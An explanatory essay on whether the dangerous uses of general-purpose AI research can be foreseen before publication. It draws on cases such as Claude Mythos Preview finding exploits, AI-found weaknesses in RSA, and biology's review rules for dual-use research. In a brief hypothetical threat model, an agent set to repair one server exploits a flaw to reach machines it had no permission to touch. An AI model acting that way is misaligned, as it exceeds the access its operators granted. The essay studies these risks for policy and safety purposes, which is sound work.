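# Predicting the dangerous applications of general-purpose AI research in advance

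## What has to be foreseen, from research result to harm

General-purpose AI means models and methods that people can use for many tasks, most of which the makers never chose. A single language model can draft letters, translate, summarise court rulings and write software. Because so much AI research goes into such models, a result obtained for one purpose can later enable a harmful use that nobody had in mind. Predicting dangerous applications means identifying such uses before researchers publish the result, or before a company trains or releases a model that builds on it.

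If a study could show in advance which AI results will prove dangerous, society could stop or guard only those results and leave the rest of the field alone. Otherwise, governments and laboratories have to choose between restricting much harmless work and dealing with dangers as they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls the policymaker's version of this choice an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

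To speak of a "dangerous result" is to speak loosely, since a research result hurts nobody by itself. Four steps separate the laboratory from the injury:

1. Research result: someone finds a new method or trains a new model.
2. Capability: thanks to the result, some model can do a thing that earlier models could not do, or did badly.
3. Application: a person, or an AI system acting on its own, puts the capability to a harmful use.
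4. Harm: the attempt succeeds, and people suffer for it.

A prediction has to cover every step on this list, and a forecaster who is right about the capability may still be wrong about what people will do with it. The usual label for such research is dual use, which means that the knowledge or technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Almost everything in general-purpose AI fits that definition, so the label does not help much in deciding which parts of the field need guarding.

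### How developers make a general-purpose model

Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods used in AI mostly harness one process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this account, the process is simpler and more opaque than ordinary software, which has a separate technique behind each skill.

The predictor is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run text from across the internet through the network. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more likely. Bengio and colleagues say this involves billions or trillions of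 examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers don't separately add skills such as translation, chess or reading computer code at this stage. Any skills the model gains come from learning to predict text.

Developers track progress in pretraining by the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines it as average surprise:

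loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of pieces in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. A piece assigned a probability of 1/2 contributes one bit of surprise and a piece assigned 1/8 contributes three, so the loss over those two pieces is two bits. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to the computing power, data and model size used in training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But because loss is an average, the same drop could come from better spelling of rare names or from a better grasp of how programs handle memory, and nobody can tell which from the figure alone.

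After pretraining, developers post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using human judgement or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check such as running a program's tests. Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted it.

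Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, a memory, or a terminal where it can run the programs it writes. With these tools it can work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many actions with little supervision. The company that connects the tools may not be the one that trained the model, so the model's makers may not know everything that others will get it to do.

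Capability therefore has to be defined broadly, as something a model can do when someone prompts it suitably, trains it further or gives it tools, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that developers who do not test rigorously may not discover all of their models' dangerous capabilities straight away. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave a new Anthropic model a set of hacking puzzles and then simulated attacks that take many steps to complete.

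### One result carried through the four steps

A hypothetical case shows what a forecaster would have to know. Suppose a university group wants models to write better code, in the hope that software will have fewer bugs. Reinforcement learning on code requires tests for the programs to pass, and hiring people to write good ones is expensive. The group finds a way to have a second model write many tests, including difficult corner cases. Its paper reports that a small model trained this way solves many more programming exercises.

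The capability this method will yield depends on what happens when a company with far more computing power applies it to a far larger model. Nasty tests reward attention to the odd inputs that make a program break, and a model that has become good at avoiding such failures may also have become good at finding them in other people's programs. Or the method may stop helping at larger scale, as many methods do. The small model's exercise scores are compatible with both outcomes.

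Suppose the large model does find flaws. A maintainer can use it to find a hole in a program and patch it, and an intruder can use it to find the same hole and write an exploit, code that breaks in through it. To say anything definite about the application, the forecaster needs a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from AI. For example, a criminal gang with no expert programmers might rent access to the model, have it search a hospital's billing software for holes, and lock the records for ransom. A threat model can also involve no criminal, as when a company sets an agent to repair one server and the agent exploits a flaw to reach machines it had no permission to touch.

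Whether harm follows depends on another kind of fact, which even an expert in machine learning would not find in the original paper. The hospital may have backups. The company that runs the model may block the gang's requests, or the makers of the billing software may have used the same model a month earlier to find and fix the flaw.

Something close to the invented case happened in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new general-purpose model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The paper describes the skill as a "downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the same improvements made the model better at patching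 flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks in its own tests, so the evidence does not come only from the developer.

Those tests establish the capability. The first application was defensive. Anthropic (2026) announced a joint project with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and others to use the model to secure critical software before similar models spread. In an exchange that the research group Epoch AI reviews, sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking benchmarks and launched without causing a cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against assuming that capability leads directly to disaster. But it is weak evidence that the capability was small, and we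 cannot tell from it how far safeguards, defenders' work or luck explain the absence of a catastrophe.

One response is to give up on forecasting applications. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions. Evaluators then don't have to guess about criminals and hospitals, but they will flag some models that would never have hurt anyone. They also need a model to test, and none exists yet when the university group is deciding whether to publish its paper.

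### Four kinds of prediction

People who disagree about whether AI dangers are predictable often have different predictions in mind. A forecaster may predict that something dangerous will come, what it will be, when it will come, or which research result it will come from. A forecaster can succeed at one of these and fail completely at the others.

Forecasts are easiest to get right when they predict only that something is coming. Pachocki's essay contains a forecast of nearly this form, though about powerful capabilities in general rather than dangerous ones. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's own measure, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The company expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7. Unlike most predictions of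 this kind, the forecast ties the arrival of new capabilities to something measurable, but a government could not use it to decide whether to call in virologists or network engineers.

Naming the danger is harder, but people have done it. In 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* listed cyber offence, deception and weapons design among the skills that developers might unintentionally train into general-purpose models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, from the same year, mentions automated cyberattacks and help with the design of bioweapons. Both papers included cyberattacks more than two years before Anthropic's model broke into browsers.

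Those lists carried no dates, and the hacking case suggests how hard dates are to predict. In March 2026, as Carlini and colleagues recall, Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, since Opus 4.6, given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. The next model did so 181 times. Forecasting from trends in loss is similarly difficult, because the trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at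 the old pace but less than eight months at the new one.

Restricting only the dangerous research requires tracing the danger to a particular result, which is the hardest thing to foresee. A government that knows only that AI will make hacking easier can pay for patches and backups. If it also knows roughly when, it can decide how fast to spend. But to stop the dangerous research, it has to know which paper to stop. There may have been no such paper in the one case where the capability plainly arrived, because its developers credit broad progress on three fronts. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that how and why AI models in general acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

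### Foreseeing a use and settling its danger

People tend to confuse two questions about dangerous applications, although a good answer to one may not answer the other. The first is whether anyone can foresee the dangerous use. The second is whether a study can show, before anyone builds or releases the system, that the probability of catastrophe from that use is below a stated bound. The study could rely on theory, testing or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

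Showing that a catastrophe is improbable takes more work than showing that it could happen, because the analyst has to cover every route through the four steps, including those nobody has thought of, rather than find one that holds up under scrutiny. Suppose that ten independent routes each carry a one per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly ten per cent, but an analyst who carefully studied any single route would estimate only one per cent.

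An analyst could in principle rule out a danger without foreseeing any specific use, by showing that a model lacks a capability that every route to the harm requires. If a model cannot write a working program, for example, nobody has to list the attacks it might have written. This approach is the best hope for those who think dangerous applications can be predicted in advance, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

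Several AI companies ran into that limit in 2025. They had foreseen that a novice might use a model's help to make a biological weapon, and they tested their new models for this before release. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help, and that the companies released them with additional safeguards.

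## Why the uses of general-purpose research are hard to foresee

Governments have controlled dual-use goods for decades, and most of those goods have few uses. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a fertiliser that bombers have also used as an explosive in trucks. A regulator who knows both uses can require sellers to check who is buying it and how much, with little burden on farmers.

A general-purpose technology is harder to control than one with a fixed set of uses because people keep finding new uses for it long after its makers have finished their work. Almost any general-purpose technology is also dual-use, since anything with enough uses will have some harmful ones. But many dual-use goods, such as fertiliser, are not general-purpose, and the rules for such goods assume that someone can list their uses.

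The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from *General purpose technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. They describe a technology that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and has "innovational complementarities". That is, advances in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it, and those industries' inventions make the technology more worth improving. Early factory owners, for example, often replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory floor in the order of the work, a layout nobody could have found by examining a motor.

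Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to explain economic growth, but complementarity also matters for predicting dangerous uses. If other people have to invent many of the uses, those uses don't yet exist when the researchers publish.

### The argument from generality

People who doubt that anyone can pick out dangerous AI research beforehand usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. One general-purpose result serves many tasks.
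2. Harmful tasks draw on the same skills as useful ones.
3. What people can do with the result depends on later inventions.
4. Therefore, inspecting the result does not reveal its dangerous uses.

The conclusion could mean that inspecting a result will miss some of its dangerous uses, or that it will miss all of them. The premises support the first claim well, and that is already a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a result as harmless. They do not establish the second, because some uses can be obvious even when no one can list them all. For example, someone who reads a paper on finding flaws in software can easily see that intruders could use the method.

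The history of language models shows that one research result can serve many tasks. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural network design that large language models went on to use. They tested it on translating English into German and French and on parsing English sentences. They expected it to have wider uses and planned to try it on images, audio and video. But nothing in the translation scores indicated that models built on the design would find security holes in software, as they now do. Most published methods are never used beyond the task they were devised for, so a reader in 2017 would also have had to pick this paper out of thousands on machine learning.

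### Drug design and the skills that harm shares with medicine

The best-known example of a harmful task that needs no new skill comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its researchers had not considered that their model could also propose toxic compounds. They took up the question for a conference in Switzerland, which Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes as a biennial meeting on biological and chemical research that might threaten national security. The model proposed such compounds in a test done only on a computer, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes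 as a thought experiment that turned into "a computational proof".

Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before", as we would expect if harmful and beneficial uses rely on the same skills. People who design medicines have to predict toxicity to avoid it, so removing that knowledge from a model would make it worse at designing medicines.

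The case supports the rest of the argument less well. The model was a specialised tool for chemists, so researchers can overlook a danger even when their work is not general-purpose. The dangerous use also did not depend on any later invention. The researchers could have foreseen it with the tools they already had, but nothing in their ordinary work had given them a reason to consider it until they were invited to the conference.

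In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay disputes how much danger the exercise revealed, calling the spectre of AI-designed chemical weapons "unreasonable" and saying the world already has enough of them. The objection is fair, because a list of candidate compounds is several steps short of a weapon and may add little for an attacker who could choose a known agent. But it doesn't refute the point about shared skills, which concerns where the capability comes from.

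Harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily when they rely on broad skills, but much less when they rely on specialised facts. Detailed knowledge of how to grow a particular dangerous pathogen is useful to a few specialised laboratories and hardly anyone else, so a developer can leave it out of the training data with little effect on people who use the model for other work, such as translating contracts. Developers cannot do the same with reasoning, mathematics or programming, because customers pay for those skills.

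### Popper on predicting future knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, supplied the best-known philosophical support for the premise about later inventions. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he set out to refute the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. Much abbreviated, his argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
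2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a forecaster could state in 2026 a theory that physicists will discover in 2030, with good enough reasons for it to count as knowledge, then the forecaster would already know the theory in 2026, and physicists would not be discovering it in 2030. Alasdair MacIntyre, who took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), imagined a person in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents it. Popper thought the limit also applied to calculating machines. He argued that a machine used to predict its own future results scientifically would produce the answer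 only after the event.

By Popper's argument, if a dangerous use of AI research requires an invention nobody has made, nobody can describe that use in full. The number of possible combinations makes prediction harder still. Suppose a new AI method becomes dangerous only when somebody combines it with two other technologies, and that 100 are available. A forecaster then has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to consider. The next new technology adds another 100 pairs, which the forecaster cannot examine until that technology is invented.

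But Popper's argument proves less than people sometimes assume. One can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. People talked about flying machines long before anyone could build one, and a cryptographer can predict that somebody will find a faster way to break a code without having found it. Most warnings about AI are predictions of this kind. Popper did not deny that scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He argued against predicting history in so far as new knowledge shapes it. His argument also does not apply to uses that need no new knowledge, such as the one that Urbina and colleagues tried.

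This argument has more force against someone who tries to show that a result is safe by listing all its uses, because they can never know that the list is complete. But someone with a general reason why the result could not lead to catastrophe would not need the list. Physicists, for example, can reject every perpetual-motion machine, including those nobody has designed yet, because they would all violate the conservation of energy.

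### Why fission was easier to foresee

Nuclear fission is the usual example of successful foresight, and a good one. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way Rutherford might be wrong. Neutrons can enter an atomic nucleus easily. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a reaction could sustain itself and grow. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones.

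The missing result came from Berlin in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and soon asked other physicists not to publish their measurements. In March, he and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons at Columbia University. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, six and a half years after the Berlin experiment.

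The link from result to weapon was short largely because it depended on one quantity. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, but if k is 2, the eightieth generation alone contains 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Physicists knew what they had to measure and why it mattered. They also hardly needed to guess how thousands of different users might behave, since only a heavily industrialized state could build the weapon.

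Even so, able people disagreed about it. Szilard recalled that in early 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi pressed him, put the chance at perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi had almost certainly split uranium himself when he bombarded it with neutrons in Rome in 1934, but he took the products for new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but physicists paid little attention, and more than four years passed before anyone showed that it had.

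Szilard did better because he worked backwards from an outcome. He started with the release of energy, asked what would make it possible, and was already looking for the missing fact when two chemists found it while looking for something else. The drug researchers recognised the danger only when a conference on weapons led them to start from a harm. Working back from one harm is easier than trying to imagine every consequence of a new result, since the possible consequences are open-ended, provided that the harm has a recognisable precondition.

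No single quantity in general-purpose AI corresponds to k. The nearest is the loss, but forecasters can't tell from a fall in the loss which skills have improved. They can work back from a cyberattack to the skill of finding software flaws, but many lines of research might produce that skill, and most of the researchers involved will be trying to do something else.

### Weaknesses in RSA

Cryptography is a recent test of the comparison, because the dangerous precondition is almost as clear as it was for fission. RSA, a widely used way to protect data, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product takes an enormous amount of computation. The product has more than 300 digits in a 1024-bit key and more than 600 in a 2048-bit key. Cryptographers have known since RSA was invented in 1977 that a faster way to find the primes would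 weaken it.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with human guidance, had found two weaknesses in the old 1024-bit version of RSA. Attackers need less computing power to break it than experts had believed. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), an account on a Dutch news site, reports that Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta of DeepMind led the work and that Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé joined as outside experts. The team attacked no real systems, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure. Since modern systems almost always use the longer keys, the finding is better evidence of a capability than of a danger to the public. It is also unclear how much the agents contributed compared with the experts who guided them.

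The harm that would come from weakening RSA had been known for almost fifty years, but knowing it would not have told anyone which AI research to watch. A reviewer looking in 2022 for the work that would one day weaken RSA would have had to consider research on mathematical reasoning, programming and agents that can pursue a long task, little of which had anything to do with encryption. The argument from generality is most persuasive in cases like this, where people know the harmful use but not which research will lead to it.

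The timing also surprised people. WATTBA reports that Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, wrote that big steps in testing such codes had usually taken years or decades. Two weeks before the announcement, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, had looked for signs that AI was making progress on the mathematics needed to break the cryptography in common use. Birch found "some, but not yet where it matters most". This was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, which already included the flaws in less critical algorithms that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in July. Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies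 said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

Part of what Birch missed was secret, and secrecy is an ordinary obstacle to forecasting, unrelated to Popper's argument. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories and the American government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. But VandeHei also reports that the companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that their progress had been much faster than expected. If so, even the people with the most information underestimated the pace.

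Another set of results from the same weeks shows how hard it would be to separate harmful research from useful research even within cryptography. Anthropic used an unreleased model to study lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption standards, and published four papers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two of those standards, though the attacks would take too many resources to be practical. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems. All four papers came from one research programme, and a rule against looking for attacks would probably have prevented the three supportive papers as well.

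Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concludes that AI "will figure things out, in ways you did not anticipate". The ways were a surprise, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, at least, was less surprised that AI had made such breakthroughs. By Mowshowitz's account, Aaronson wrote on 25 November that the laboratories almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic discoveries, and predicted that some would break systems in current use. The official warning came a week later, although neither the government nor the companies said that anyone had broken such a system.

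### Dangers that people named years ahead

Aaronson's forecast points to the best reply to the argument from generality, which is that people named the main classes of danger early. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018, four months before OpenAI released the first GPT model. They grouped the threats under digital, physical and political security. Their scenarios included automated discovery of software flaws, fraudulent messages tailored to each victim, drone swarm attacks and personalised disinformation. Chemical and biological weapons were not among their headings, but Urbina and colleagues had published their warning about chemical weapons by 2022, and papers on AI risk were discussing biological weapons by 2023.

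Brundage and colleagues named many dangers of AI in 2018, so the uses of general-purpose AI are unlikely to be as hard to foresee as the argument suggests. They therefore asked researchers to contact the people who might be affected whenever a harmful application is foreseeable.

In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that a danger would emerge. They also predicted fairly well what it would be, using scenarios much more specific than the word "cyber". They considered technologies that already existed or looked plausible within about five years, but did not predict when any particular attack would happen. Nor did they identify which research result would be responsible. *Attention Is All You Need* had been public for eight months when the report appeared, and most readers still saw it as a paper about translation.

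Restricting the right research requires knowing much more than naming the right danger does, and the difference can be roughly measured in bits of information. Suppose the next serious danger is equally likely to fall into any of four classes: cyber, biological, chemical or manipulation. Listing all four provides no information about which comes next, while correctly picking one provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Correctly picking the one responsible paper out of 10,000 provides log₂ 10,000, or a little over 13 bits. These figures are only illustrative, because the classes are not equally likely and there may be no single responsible paper.

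A forecast can still help defenders even if it gets the cause of the danger wrong. Cryptographers have expected for decades that quantum computers would one day break RSA and similar systems, so they designed "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. In 2026 the threat came from AI running on ordinary computers, but the new standards still work as a defence because they do not share the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. The schedule for adopting them, however, was too slow. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, a presidential order of June 2026 had given American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. In December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately. The two AI companies moved their own deadline from several years away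 to the first half of 2027.

Knowing the class of danger may also let a government restrict the last stage of research without restricting the general methods behind it. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause their work on the mathematics of encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed the story, while *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had made such a request. Any such request would have come after the companies had models capable of the work. Such a pause can keep people from using a model to look for weaknesses in codes, but the model keeps its mathematical ability, which people can still apply to new uses as they think of them.

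## Screening AI research for dangerous results before publication

Biologists have spent half a century working out which experiments need review before they are done or before their results are published. They call such work dual-use research of concern. The words "of concern" distinguish it from the rest of biology, nearly all of which is dual-use. Some researchers have proposed applying the same idea to AI.

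### How biologists came to list dangerous experiments

In 1974, soon after researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked others in the field to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, matched each class to a level of containment, and advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on this approach. NIH (2026) has drafted a replacement that would cover all biohazards.

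The scientists at Asilomar worried mostly about accidents, such as an altered bacterium escaping from a laboratory. Concern that hostile readers might misuse published results grew after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed, in a document known as the Fink report, that seven kinds of experiment should trigger a review. A year later researchers published their reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) recount in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the researchers added a statement late in revision saying the work would help protect public health, and that this addition set off a lively debate. A fiercer debate followed in 2012 over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Restrictions on publishing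 that work lasted only a few months, but a freeze on federal funding for such research continued until 2017.

The American government adopted its first policy on research of concern in 2012. It listed 15 agents and toxins and required a review of work that made any of them deadlier or easier to spread, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) had a considerably longer list. Most reviews under that policy were for research that involved a listed agent and was expected to produce one of nine outcomes, such as drug resistance or an ability to evade diagnostic tests. Reviewers then had to judge whether someone could misuse the resulting knowledge to pose a significant threat "with no, or only minor, modification".

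The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy on 20 July 2026 and dropped the list of agents. The new rules apply to any microbe or biological toxin capable of causing harm. They name seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund research with a substantial risk of such an outcome if the consequences for society could be seriously negative, and an independent body reviews borderline projects.

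Dropping the list closed a gap, since a new or altered pathogen can be dangerous without being listed, but it also made the rules less clear. A scientist can look up whether anthrax is on a list but has to judge what counts as "significant negative societal consequences". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

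### Whether AI research meets the same conditions

Reviewers in biology can start by asking which organism an experiment uses, even without an official list of dangerous agents. The anthrax bacterium, for example, is known to be dangerous before anyone proposes an experiment on it. AI research uses algorithms, data and computer chips, none of which causes disease. The closest equivalents to a listed agent are a dataset about pathogens and a finished model that already has a dangerous capability.

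Biologists can also often tell from a proposal what an experiment will produce. For example, a team may propose to pass bird flu from ferret to ferret until it spreads through the air. One test in both the 2024 and 2026 policies is whether people with the relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Experiments can still surprise biologists, as when Australian researchers reported in 2001 that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. But researchers who train general models routinely have trouble predicting their results, because dangerous skills can arrive together with useful ones, as they did in Claude Mythos Preview.

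The phrase "no, or only minor, modification" limits biology's definition so that it doesn't cover all the earlier research behind a dangerous result. The definition covers a recipe for a more transmissible virus, but it did not cover *Attention Is All You Need*, because years of further work and far larger training runs lay between the transformer and a model that could break into browsers. Reviewers who applied the definition correctly in 2017 would have approved the paper. The definition fits the weights of a finished model much better, since a user may only have to type a request.

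Screening also requires someone with the authority to impose it. American universities depend on federal money, so the government can make them set up review committees of at least five experts. It can also cut off funds for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, even when the danger was unanticipated. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the government lacks this power over the main developers of generative AI, which rely on private money. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, adds that research inside companies need not go through the usual academic publication process.

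A list of agents also helps reviewers hold back fewer harmless papers. Suppose that 10 papers out of 10,000 are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. They will flag 8 dangerous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the papers they hold back are dangerous. If a list first narrows the field to 200 papers that include all 10 dangerous ones, the same reviewers will flag 8 dangerous papers and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so almost half of the papers they hold back are dangerous. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why equally careful reviewers could do a tolerable job in virology and a very poor one in machine learning.

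### A draft list for AI

One way to see how far AI differs from biology is to try writing the list.

| Draft entry | What a reviewer could see in a proposal | What else the entry would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on data about how pathogens spread or evade immunity | The dataset | Some vaccine research and disease surveillance |
| Training a model to write exploits for unpatched software | The tasks that earn a reward | Much defensive security research |
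| Having one model write tests for another model's code | The method, but no harm | Ordinary work on software quality |
| A better optimiser | The method, but no harm | Every field that trains neural networks |
| A longer context | The method, but no harm | Legal, medical and programming tools |

Reviewers can screen for dangerous pathogen data because biologists already know which organisms are dangerous. They can also screen for exploits, but withholding those results hurts defenders, who need to know whether a flaw is exploitable before they decide how fast to patch it.

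Screening fails for proposals such as a better optimiser or a longer context, because a reviewer could understand them fully and still have no reason to stop one rather than another. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. If a better one cuts the computing needed to reach a given loss by a third, a training run that cost $9 million will cost $6 million, whether the developer is building a translator or a hacking tool. The context is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a longer one lets a lawyer load a whole case file and an intruder load a whole program.

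An AI screening policy that listed outcomes instead of methods, as the 2026 biology policy does, could still cover much general-purpose research. One entry might be "research likely to improve a model's ability to find software flaws". Carlini and colleagues attribute that ability to general progress in code, reasoning and autonomy, so the entry would cover a large part of the work on all three.

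Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote, for language models, all seven categories of concern that an American biosecurity board had set out in 2007. A change in the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect became the falling cost of models, which widens the range of people able to misuse them. Greater susceptibility in a host population became society's growing reliance on AI-generated text. They concluded that language models and generative AI research can count as research of concern, but did not suggest prohibiting it. A journal editor could not use this label to decide which of two papers to hold back, though it may describe the field reasonably well, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis valued it partly for its political and symbolic effect.

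The American government has placed its check after the computational stage, even where an entry for AI would be easy to write. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. For AI itself, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Nextgov also describes an open letter from June 2026 in which technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This check would also come at a physical step that someone can recognise.

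### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Finding a dangerous use for a result is not enough to decide whether to publish it, because publication can also help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for weighing the help publication gives attackers against the help it gives defenders. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so a result could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

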